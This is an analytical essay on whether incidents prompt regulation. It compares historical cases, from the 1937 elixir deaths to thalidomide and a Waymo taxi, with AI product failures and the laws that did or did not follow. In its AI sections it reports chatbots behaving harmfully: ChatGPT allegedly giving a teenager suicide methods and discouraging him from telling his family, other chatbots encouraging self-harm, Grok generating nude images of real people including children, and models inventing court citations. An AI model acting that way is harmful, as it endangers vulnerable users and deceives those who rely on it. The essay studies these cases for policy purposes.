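The U.S. Congress (1988) wrote the Video Privacy Protection Act to override only state and local laws that require disclosures it forbids, so states could pass stricter laws. Michigan, for example, also protects records of book purchases. The act has outlasted video shops, and lawyers still publish advice about it, such as Law360's *What Businesses Need To Know To Avoid VPPA Class Actions*.

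### *WarGames* and the 414s

In the film *WarGames*, released in American cinemas in June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. That summer the FBI identified a group of young hackers in Milwaukee who called themselves the 414s, after their area code. They had broken into about sixty computers, including some at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York, often with passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

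The intruders deleted some of the cancer centre's billing records, which cost the centre about $1,500. The intrusions mostly affected the computers' operators, but doctors used the centre's machine in radiation treatment, so it was easy to imagine much worse harm. In September a House subcommittee watched a clip of the film and heard testimony from one of the 414s, who was 17.

A senator had already introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, and many states had their own laws. In October 1984, sixteen months after the film opened, Congress passed the first federal computer crime law as part of a much larger crime bill. The law covered unauthorised access to classified information, to bank and credit records, and to government computers. Congress broadened it in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law against hacking.

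The film also affected computer security policy more directly. President Reagan watched it on the weekend it opened and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in was possible. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, the general replied a week later that the problem was much worse than that. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers. Many in Congress did not want a military agency supervising civilian systems, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 gave that job to the National Bureau of Standards.

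The film's effect is hard to separate from that of the 414s, because the 414s proved that teenagers could carry out the kind of break-in the film made people imagine. Reagan's reaction to the film probably mattered more to the directive than the rest of the audience's, since he could order an inquiry and it found real weaknesses.

### Dolly the sheep

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. The clone, Dolly, had been born the previous July. No person had been harmed, but the announcement suggested that someone might soon clone a human being, which many people found repugnant. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts with adult cells, so trying the same method on people would also have been very dangerous for the women and babies involved.

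When news of Dolly the cloned sheep broke in February 1997, nobody in Washington had prepared a law on human cloning, although Congress had already banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. Within ten days President Clinton prohibited the use of federal money to clone human beings and asked private researchers to hold off voluntarily. In June a federal bioethics commission recommended a temporary ban on creating a child by cloning, whether with public or private money.

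Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. Almost all its members opposed cloning to produce a child, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. Some would accept only a ban on both, and others only a ban that still allowed the research. The House passed the broader ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither kind of ban. Several states adopted bans of their own, and Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned human embryo in a woman.

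Congress dropped the disputed library section of the video act and passed the rest. With cloning, many legislators thought the disputed part was the more important one. Alarm about Dolly therefore led quickly to a narrow executive order but never to a federal statute, even though there was near-agreement on the outcome that had frightened people.

### Pokémon Go in the parks

The mobile game Pokémon Go, released in July 2016, sent players to real places to catch imaginary creatures. Crowds of players trampled a protected dune area in Chicago and left litter in Lake Park in Milwaukee. The people affected were mainly neighbours, park staff and other visitors.

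No one had a proposal ready for regulating games played in public places, because few people had thought about them. In Illinois, a state legislator introduced a bill nicknamed "Pidgey's Law", after a creature in Pokémon Go. The bill, which did not pass, would have fined developers who failed to remove a site from a game within two business days of a request from its owner or manager.

In February 2017, seven months after Pokémon Go came out, Milwaukee County adopted an ordinance requiring companies to get a permit before using county parks in augmented-reality games. The developer of a different game, a version of poker played at real locations, sued. In July 2017 a federal judge blocked the ordinance as a probable violation of free speech, and the county abandoned it.

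Both measures dealt with the visible nuisance of crowds in parks, but the game was more dangerous when people played it while driving. Two researchers at Purdue University later linked it to additional crashes in one Indiana county, including some with deaths and injuries. They found the pattern only by comparing thousands of police reports, so legislators had no single event to react to.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

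In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide as a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require it to test.

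More than 100 people in fifteen states died, many of them children being treated for sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied a solution in alcohol, and it contained no alcohol. Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution".

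A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft it, wrote its history within months of its passage. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, he says there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. The dispute was over how much it would demand of the food, drug and cosmetics industries. Cavers admits to being a biased judge, but a campaigner for the law had little reason to invent a point that makes the disaster less important.

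President Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June 1938, about eight and a half months after doctors first reported the deaths. Ballentine concludes that the disaster hastened the law. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) describes the whole law as a reaction to the disaster, which is hard to reconcile with five years of earlier bills.

The evidence is stronger that the deaths changed the law's contents. Cavers thinks the disaster could have happened even under the earlier bills, because they would have let the FDA seize a dangerous drug but would not have made the company prove its safety before selling it. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced separate bills on new drugs, and Congress added a version of Chapman's to the main bill. A company now had to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe, and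 could sell it if the FDA did not object within sixty days.

The deaths did much less to strengthen the rest of the bill. In January 1938, three months after the disaster, the House voted 107 to 10 to leave control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which in most cases could only order an advertiser to stop. A few members tried and failed to add fines for false advertisements. Apple growers, who feared limits on pesticide residues, then won a provision that made it easier for courts to block the new regulations, though negotiators from the two chambers softened it.

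The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examine the same law in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), beginning with what scholars call the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes elected officials to regulate. Newspapers and radio stations carried warnings about the elixir, but the press almost ignored the bill, which Cavers attributes largely to fear of losing advertising revenue. As far as Cavers could tell, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the bill passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

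An outcry for this particular bill therefore seems an unlikely explanation. The effect probably came through officials and legislators already working on the bill. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, used the deaths to argue publicly for control over new drugs, and pointed out that the agency could act only on a "technical and trivial charge". According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Carpenter's later book on the agency documents how FDA officials exploited such opportunities to expand their influence.

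The act is still the basis of American drug regulation. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress hastily adopted animal testing as the measure of safety, and that this tied the drug industry for decades to a method that predicts human reactions poorly. In the case of the elixir, though, Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have shown it was lethal.

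### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. More than 10,000 affected babies were born in the early 1960s, mainly in Europe and Australia, according to the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed the drug's approval by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Meanwhile, the manufacturer had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for trials, and the FDA identified seventeen American cases.

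For the United States this was mostly a near miss. Under the 1938 act a drug could go on sale unless the FDA objected in time, so the result had depended heavily on one reviewer's persistence, though people could have taken it as proof that the existing safeguards worked.

Senator Estes Kefauver had written the bill before Congress to deal with other problems, the high price of medicines and misleading advertising, on which he had been holding hearings since 1959. By the summer of 1962 the bill was losing momentum. In July Kefauver alerted the press to the story of thalidomide and Kelsey, and President Kennedy signed a much-changed bill on 10 October.

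A Senate committee had already removed most of the bill's price-competition provisions before the thalidomide story broke. Afterwards, Congress strengthened the safety provisions. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that the final version emphasised safety and effectiveness. Companies now had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a drug worked, and those requirements have lasted. Kefauver fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, although the bill had by then lost much of its original purpose.

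The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, objects that the new law would have done little or nothing to prevent the harm that prompted it, and that it caused deaths by slowing the development of useful drugs. The first objection is fair when applied to the requirement for proof of effectiveness, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and the FDA had kept it off the American market without the new law. However, the law also tightened control of experimental drugs. *Orphans in the Market* describes how, before then, companies could send such drugs to qualified investigators as long as the label identified them as experimental. Thalidomide had reached many American patients this way.

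The thalidomide case does not fit neatly under either harmless incidents or disasters, because the damage was enormous but fell mostly on people whom Congress did not represent. Reports linking the drug to deformities had appeared in 1961, yet Kefauver's bill was still making little progress when the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962. This suggests that the foreign cases alone were not enough, and that American legislators needed to see how close the danger had come to their own voters.

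### A pedestrian and a cat

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

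Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash that killed Herzberg. The order applied only to Uber, which never resumed testing there. The House had already passed a bill that would have loosened the rules on driverless cars by exempting many more of them from federal safety standards and limiting what states could require. The Senate's version failed at the end of 2018. Several senators had objected to it before the crash, so Herzberg's death may have strengthened their case without deciding the outcome.

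On 27 October 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in San Francisco. Neighbours built a shrine, and the story spread around the world. A member of the city's Board of Supervisors proposed a resolution asking California to let the voters of each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. State agencies issue the permits, so the resolution could not bind Waymo. No binding rule had followed by the end of 2025.

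The cat's death drew a lot of sympathy but revealed little about the danger to people, and city politicians had no rule ready and no power to adopt one. Other driverless car incidents show how much regulators' existing powers matter. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her down, and California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. They did not hurt any children, but passing the buses was already illegal, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation. Waymo recalled its software that December.

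By the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a general law on driverless cars. The federal road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, though it relaxed the rules in 2025. The states decide whether and how the cars may operate, and their rules differ widely. California requires permits, and a law it passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Texas had few requirements until 2025, when it passed a law requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless services.

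### The cases side by side

The table measures time from when each incident became news in the United States, or from release for the film and the game.

| Incident | Damage | Proposal beforehand | First binding measure | What it covered | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bork's rentals, 1987 | One family's privacy | Similar laws on other records | 13 months | Video records, but not library records | Yes |
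| *WarGames* and the 414s, 1983 | About $1,500 at one site | Bill from 1977, state laws | 15 months (directive), 16 (statute) | Government computer security, some hacking | Directive partly, statute yes |
| Dolly, 1997 | None to people | No cloning bill | Under 10 days | Federal funding only | Yes, but no federal statute followed |
| Pokémon Go, 2016 | Litter, trampled plants (crashes found later) | None | 7 months | Games in one county's parks | No, a court blocked it |
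| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Bill from 1933 | 8½ months | Safety of new drugs, among much else | Yes |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Over 10,000 babies, 17 of them American cases | Bill on drug prices | 3 months | Safety, effectiveness, drug trials | Yes |
| Elaine Herzberg, 2018 | One death | Bill to loosen rules | 8 days | One company's tests in Arizona | Yes |
| KitKat, 2025 | One cat | None | None by the end of 2025 | – | – |

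More harmful incidents did not consistently lead to faster regulation. The two fastest measures came from a president and a governor who could act alone, one after a death and the other after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. The outcomes fit better with whether there was already an earlier bill or a similar law. All four incidents that led to a federal statute had such a bill or law, while Dolly and Pokémon Go had neither. Greater harm may have led to stricter rules, since the two drug laws placed far heavier obligations on an industry than the video act did. However, these are only eight cases, and most of them are famous because a government responded.

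### Why remembered cases overstate the power of incidents

Researchers often start from a law and look back for the incident that preceded it. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the regulation of cars, aircraft and other technologies and describes its history as "a path studded with incidents". Lupo reasonably argues that incidents should matter because they reveal weaknesses in complex systems that nobody could identify beforehand. But a history that starts from laws leaves out the incidents after which nothing changed, so it cannot show how often incidents lead to rules.

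One of those forgotten incidents happened in the United States seven years before the elixir. During Prohibition, poor Americans drank a ginger extract called "jake" for its alcohol. In 1930 an illegal supplier added a chemical to it that turned out to damage the nerves, and tens of thousands of people lost the use of their feet and legs. Wilcox (2008) reports in *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* that public policy did not change. Two men received fines and probation, and one of them later went to prison. A victims' association that claimed 30,000 members asked the federal government for compensation and got none.

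Jake injured far more people than the elixir killed, and the same weak drug law was in force both times. Wilcox points to the victims' reputation to explain the different responses. Many jake victims were blamed by their neighbours, and some blamed themselves, for causing their paralysis by drinking. The elixir's victims were patients who had followed a doctor's orders or bought an ordinary medicine. The progress of legislation also differed, since nobody in government was promoting a new drug law in 1930, but by 1937 a bill had been through four years of revision. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

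Other harmful drugs of the 1930s also failed to produce a law by themselves. When Campbell spoke about the elixir, he reminded his audience that dinitrophenol, a drug sold some years earlier, had killed and blinded people and was still doing so. In 1933 the FDA put such products on display in an exhibition that a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors". One was a radium tonic that killed its users slowly, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*. The bill still stalled for years after the exhibition opened.

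Governments also adopt some rules without a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the elixir and thalidomide as examples of oversight that came only after serious incidents, but it also describes the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Aviation leaders campaigned for that law because they believed that aircraft would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards. The campaign for a new drug law began similarly, four years before anyone drank the elixir, with books about consumer protection and an official who had read them.

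Historians who start from laws and look back at the incidents before them can misjudge which kind of incident is more likely to prompt regulation. Suppose that over some decades there are 200 deadly incidents and 2,000 harmless but widely shared ones. A binding rule follows 10 of the deadly incidents (5 percent) and 20 of the harmless ones (1 percent). A deadly incident is therefore five times as likely to be followed by a rule. But because two-thirds of the 30 rules came after harmless incidents, a historian who looks only at the rules may wrongly conclude that harmless incidents are more likely to prompt one.

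Governments would have adopted some of those rules even without the incidents. If a rule appears in 0.8 percent of comparable periods without any incident, coincidence would account for about 16 of the rules that followed the 2,000 harmless incidents and between 1 and 2 of those that followed the 200 deadly ones. The harmless incidents would then have caused about 4 rules and the deadly ones about 8, which is the opposite of the historian's impression.

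The way people remember laws is also biased toward incidents. Once a law has passed, its supporters have a reason to keep telling the story of the incident, because a story about a judge's video rentals is easier to remember than a commission's report from 1977. Documents from the time partly correct for this, and the strongest evidence in these cases comes from comparing a bill's text before and after an incident. Before October 1937, the drug bill did not require companies to prove safety, but by the following June it did. Kefauver's bill gained stronger controls on experimental drugs after thalidomide became news. Such comparisons show how an incident changed a rule's content more reliably than they show whether the rule would have passed without it.

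### What a fair sample would need

A fair study would choose its incidents before looking at what governments did next. Researchers could take every event of a certain kind over a fixed period, such as every driverless-car crash that companies had to report, and follow each one for perhaps five years. They would have to include comparable places and periods without an incident, to learn how often rules appear anyway. They would also have to record separately the damage, the news coverage, the state of any existing proposal and the regulator's powers, because all of these are mixed together in the famous cases.

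Researchers would need roughly 280 incidents of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 5 percent and 1 percent at the usual level of statistical significance (7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.04²). Few technologies have had that many widely known incidents, so a study would probably have to combine several technologies or countries.

Researchers could start with mass poisonings by diethylene glycol, which has caused similar disasters under very different governments. *Diethylene glycol*, an article on the chemical's continuing danger in medicines, lists poisonings in Argentina, Bangladesh, India and Nigeria between 1990 and 1998. In 2022 contaminated syrups killed more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines*. Because the chemical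 and the type of victim vary little, researchers could concentrate on differences in press coverage, existing proposals and the strength of each country's drug regulator. There are too few of these disasters to estimate precisely how often one leads to a rule, but they would at least include countries where little changed.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an effect. A study that recorded only new restrictions would miss the possibility that Herzberg's death helped stop Congress from loosening the rules. It would also count Milwaukee County's permit rule as a success, although a court blocked it within five months.

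## What followed viral jokes and real injuries from AI products

Nobody has followed a representative sample of AI incidents long enough to see which led to rules. But enough AI products have failed in public since 2016 to compare the failures that made people laugh with those that injured someone. Large collections of news reports also give a rough idea of how often authorities respond to an incident.

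### How often authorities act after an AI incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) examines what people did after AI incidents that reached the press. It uses 9,705 entries from three public collections: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. A language model read one news article for each entry and listed the steps that anyone took in response.

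The model then sorted these steps into 32 types in eight groups. Four groups, taken from an existing list of precautions, cover governance, technical security, daily operations, and transparency. The researchers added the other four, which cover product restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial remedies, and denial.

The model found no response in 2,803 entries, or 29 percent, and the researchers classified almost all the rest. Legal and regulatory action appeared in 33.5 to 44.6 percent of the classified entries, depending on the collection. These figures overstate how often authorities acted because they include lawsuits by private people.

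A narrower type covers only actions by governments and regulators. The model assigned it to 1,209 of the OECD's entries and 251 of AIAAIC's, or 17 percent of each collection. This type includes opening an investigation as well as passing a law, so even this share is not the rate at which incidents lead to rules.

The figure could be too high or too low. Reporters are more likely to write about a fine than about an engineer's repair, which makes official action look more common than it is. But the researchers generally used the first article linked to each incident, and an article from the week of an incident can't cover a law passed a year later. The model's sorting seems reliable. When two people labelled 300 entries by hand, its labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other.

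It is harder to say how often companies withdraw a faulty product. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found evidence of a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 percent of 480 incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues found restrictions on the product or its use in only about 20 to 25 percent of their classified entries. Mumtaz and colleagues searched for keywords such as "shutdown" and left out scams and deliberate misuse, so the two figures are not really comparable.

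Neither study separates amusing incidents from harmful ones, so that comparison has to rest on individual cases.

### Jokes that companies dealt with themselves

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

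No binding rule can be traced to Tay. California passed a law on bots in 2018, but it dealt with bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote, and Tay had never pretended to be human.

In March 2023 a construction worker from Chicago used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, and many people took it for a photograph. Midjourney suspended its free trials a few days later. Its chief executive, David Holz, blamed people who were opening throwaway accounts to get free images, so the suspension may have been unrelated to the Pope picture.

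Rules on labelling fake images were older than the picture. The European Commission had proposed labels for deepfakes in April 2021, and China's labelling rules took effect in January 2023. The picture probably did no more than give supporters of such rules a good example.

In May 2024, screenshots spread of a Google AI summary that recommended putting glue on pizza. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. No regulation followed, but Google announced more than a dozen changes to its AI summaries, including showing fewer of them for nonsensical questions and relying less on satire and forum posts.

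An embarrassing mistake can cost a company a lot of money without drawing a regulator's attention. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a 2023 promotional video in which Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Google's parent company fell by as much as 9 percent in a day, wiping out about $100 billion of market value. Google responded by announcing a programme of outside testers.

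Hardly anyone apart from Google's shareholders could claim that the company had wronged them in the Pope, pizza and Bard cases. The companies could also fix the fault or withdraw the product at little cost. Tay was different because its messages insulted whole groups of people, but in 2016 no legislator had a bill on chatbots ready.

These cases fit the experiments in which humour made problems seem less serious, but they don't confirm that finding, because the lack of a victim or a financial loss would explain the inaction just as well.

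### Invented court cases

Some incidents that did little damage led to rules anyway. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over an injured knee, and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The *New York Times* reported the story on 27 May 2023. In June the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Three days after that report, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers in his courtroom to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Starr told reporters that he had begun writing the order at a conference where speakers showed chatbots inventing cases. The New York case may therefore not have caused the order, though it may have made it famous.

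Judges objected to the fake citations, which wasted their time and attributed invented opinions to real colleagues. Federal rules already required lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before signing a brief, and judges could set requirements for their own courtrooms without going through a legislature. Dozens of other judges issued orders on AI over the following months.

In November 2023, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a broader certification requirement. Many lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, and the court dropped the proposal in June 2024.

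Lawyers have continued to file invented citations. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a later case in Utah, where a court made a lawyer refund his client and pay the other side's fees, and one in California, where two firms had to pay $31,000. In both cases, the judges relied on their general powers to punish misconduct. The orders on AI may have warned some lawyers, but courts did not need them to punish those who still filed invented citations.

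### A fake Drake song and Tennessee's voice law

In April 2023 an anonymous musician released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd. Millions of people played it before Universal Music, both singers' record company, got streaming services to take it down. The financial damage was small, but record companies could see that anyone might soon be able to copy their artists' voices.

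Tennessee, the home of the country music industry, had protected people's names, photographs and likenesses from commercial use since 1984, when it passed a law to settle who controlled Elvis Presley's image after his death. The ELVIS Act extended that protection to voices. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March 2024, about eleven months after the song came out.

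The act goes further than was needed to address the song. It lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. It also lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract to them, which suggests that these companies had the most influence on the drafting.

As with Robert Bork's video rentals, legislators only had to add an item to existing protections. But the song was just the best-known example of voice cloning, and Tennessee's music industry might well have asked for the law without it.

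### Two complaints about Gemini

In February 2024, a user in India posted a response from Google's chatbot Gemini to the question of whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini had answered that some experts described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's existing rules for online platforms.

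About a week later, on 1 March, the ministry issued an advisory that told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Start-up founders protested, and Chandrasekhar said three days later that the advisory applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labelling of unreliable models but dropped the need for permission.

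The government probably acted quickly because the person with the grievance was its head and a general election was a few weeks away. The permission requirement lasted only two weeks because, in the haste, nobody had worked out who would grant permission or on what grounds. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could bind companies, so this is a borderline case of adoption. In November 2025 India published national guidelines on AI that favoured relying on existing laws.

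The other complaint was that Gemini, when asked for historical scenes, produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February 2024 and restored the feature that August, at first only for paying customers. American conservatives took the pictures as proof that Google had built its politics into the product, but they did not control the White House at the time.

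Donald Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, seventeen months after the pictures appeared. Its opening section cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, without naming Google. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies.

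The order needed no vote in Congress because a president can direct how agencies spend money on software. For the same reason, it covers only what the government buys, and a company may sell a different model to everyone else. Google had fixed the fault long before, so the pictures served mainly as an example to support a policy that Trump's supporters already wanted. This sequence fits Kingdon's account of policymaking, since people remembered the problem but the government acted on it only after the politics changed.

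### Teenagers' suicides and California's chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, and newspapers across the country covered the case. On 30 January 2025, California legislators introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion chatbots", according to Digital Policy Alert.

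Senator Steve Padilla, who authored California's SB 243, cited the Florida death as the reason the bill was needed. The California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, *SB 243* (2025), also describes a Texas teenager whom a chatbot allegedly encouraged to harm himself and a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza.

In August 2025 a case closer to home became public. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his family. One might expect the bill to have become stricter. Instead, legislators weakened it nine days after the lawsuit:

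- Companies would report on themselves, where an earlier version had required outside audits.
- Regular reminders that the chatbot is not human would go only to users whom the company knows to be minors.
- Smart speakers and some video game characters would be exempt.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called what remained of the bill "little more than value signaling". TechNet, an industry association, still opposed the bill because it let users sue and might cover general-purpose chatbots. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) records that the bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

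Under the final text, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis line. The company must also remind users it knows are minors every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

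On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots. The Raine family and other parents kept campaigning, and in 2026 Padilla and two colleagues introduced SB 1119, which they called Adam's Law. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's authors.

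Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026, together with other bills that included limits on social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Adam's Law restores the independent audits that legislators had cut a year earlier and goes well beyond them. Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot. They must also take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and messages that isolate a child from friends and family.

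The largest change concerns users' ages. SB 243 protected minors only if the company knew their age, so companies had a reason not to ask. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must now either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. In apps, it can mostly rely on an age signal that a separate California law of October 2025 requires from the phone's operating system. The act takes effect in January 2027, and most duties start that July.

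New York passed a law on companion chatbots a few months before California's SB 243, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Colorado followed in 2026.

How far chatbots caused these deaths is still disputed, but California's legislators evidently acted without waiting for proof. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute told a 2026 conference that causes are hard to prove when the evidence lies in private conversations. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Gill Whitehead of Oxford University spoke at the same event of society's "very low tolerance for harm to children".

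### Fake nude pictures, from school corridors to Grok

In the autumn of 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls in their classes. Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, could not get the pictures of her off Snapchat for months. The company removed them after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the session ended, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about eighteen months after the school cases became national news.

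The Take It Down Act built on existing law. Nearly every state already punished people for sharing real intimate pictures without consent, and since 2022 victims had been able to sue in federal court. The act makes it a federal crime to publish such pictures, whether real or fake, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups objected that people could abuse the 48-hour limit to get lawful material taken down.

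Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which began in May 2026. That month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) shows that by September the FTC was inviting the public to report platforms that missed the deadline. The rule has therefore lasted into early enforcement, but it is too soon to know whether platforms remove images faster.

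A much larger episode began in late December 2025, before the removal duty took effect, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Elon Musk, who controls X, at first treated it as a joke. According to Techdirt, he asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect". The feature was a viral joke to some people and a serious violation to others, and governments responded despite the jokes.

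Governments responded most quickly by using powers they already had. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission and California's attorney general also opened investigations.

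Britain's Parliament had also made it a crime in 2025 to create an intimate image of someone without consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. They did so within weeks of the Grok episode. X meanwhile limited the feature to paying subscribers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Slower measures were still arriving in late 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading, and in October it was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology under a bill that legislators had been considering since early 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, sued in July 2026 to block the ban as unconstitutional. Techdirt, a critic of Musk, agrees with the company that the law is far too broad.

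### A fake president on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay at home. It is arguable whether this counts as a real harm, since nobody has shown that the call changed anyone's behaviour, but it was an attempt to cheat identifiable people out of a vote.

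The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, responded eighteen days later, on 8 February. It ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls that use an "artificial" voice covers voices made with AI, so such calls generally need the recipient's consent. The agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, so its staff had already studied the question.

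The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned the calls, $6 million. Its ruling on cloned voices does not cover a fake candidate in an online video. The ruling also became easier to challenge in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in another case that district judges need not accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge would probably still agree that a cloned voice is artificial.

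### Real harms that led to no new rule

Some real harms from AI products led to no new rules. The Belgian man in the California analysis died in 2023, before either of the American teenagers, and his story was reported around the world, but Belgium did not pass a comparable law. He was an adult, his widow remained anonymous, and no legislator had a bill on chatbots to promote.

In other cases, existing law offered a remedy. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for people travelling after a death in the family. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his sons, and he complained to the data protection authority. Popchanovska and colleagues found no report of a decision in his case.

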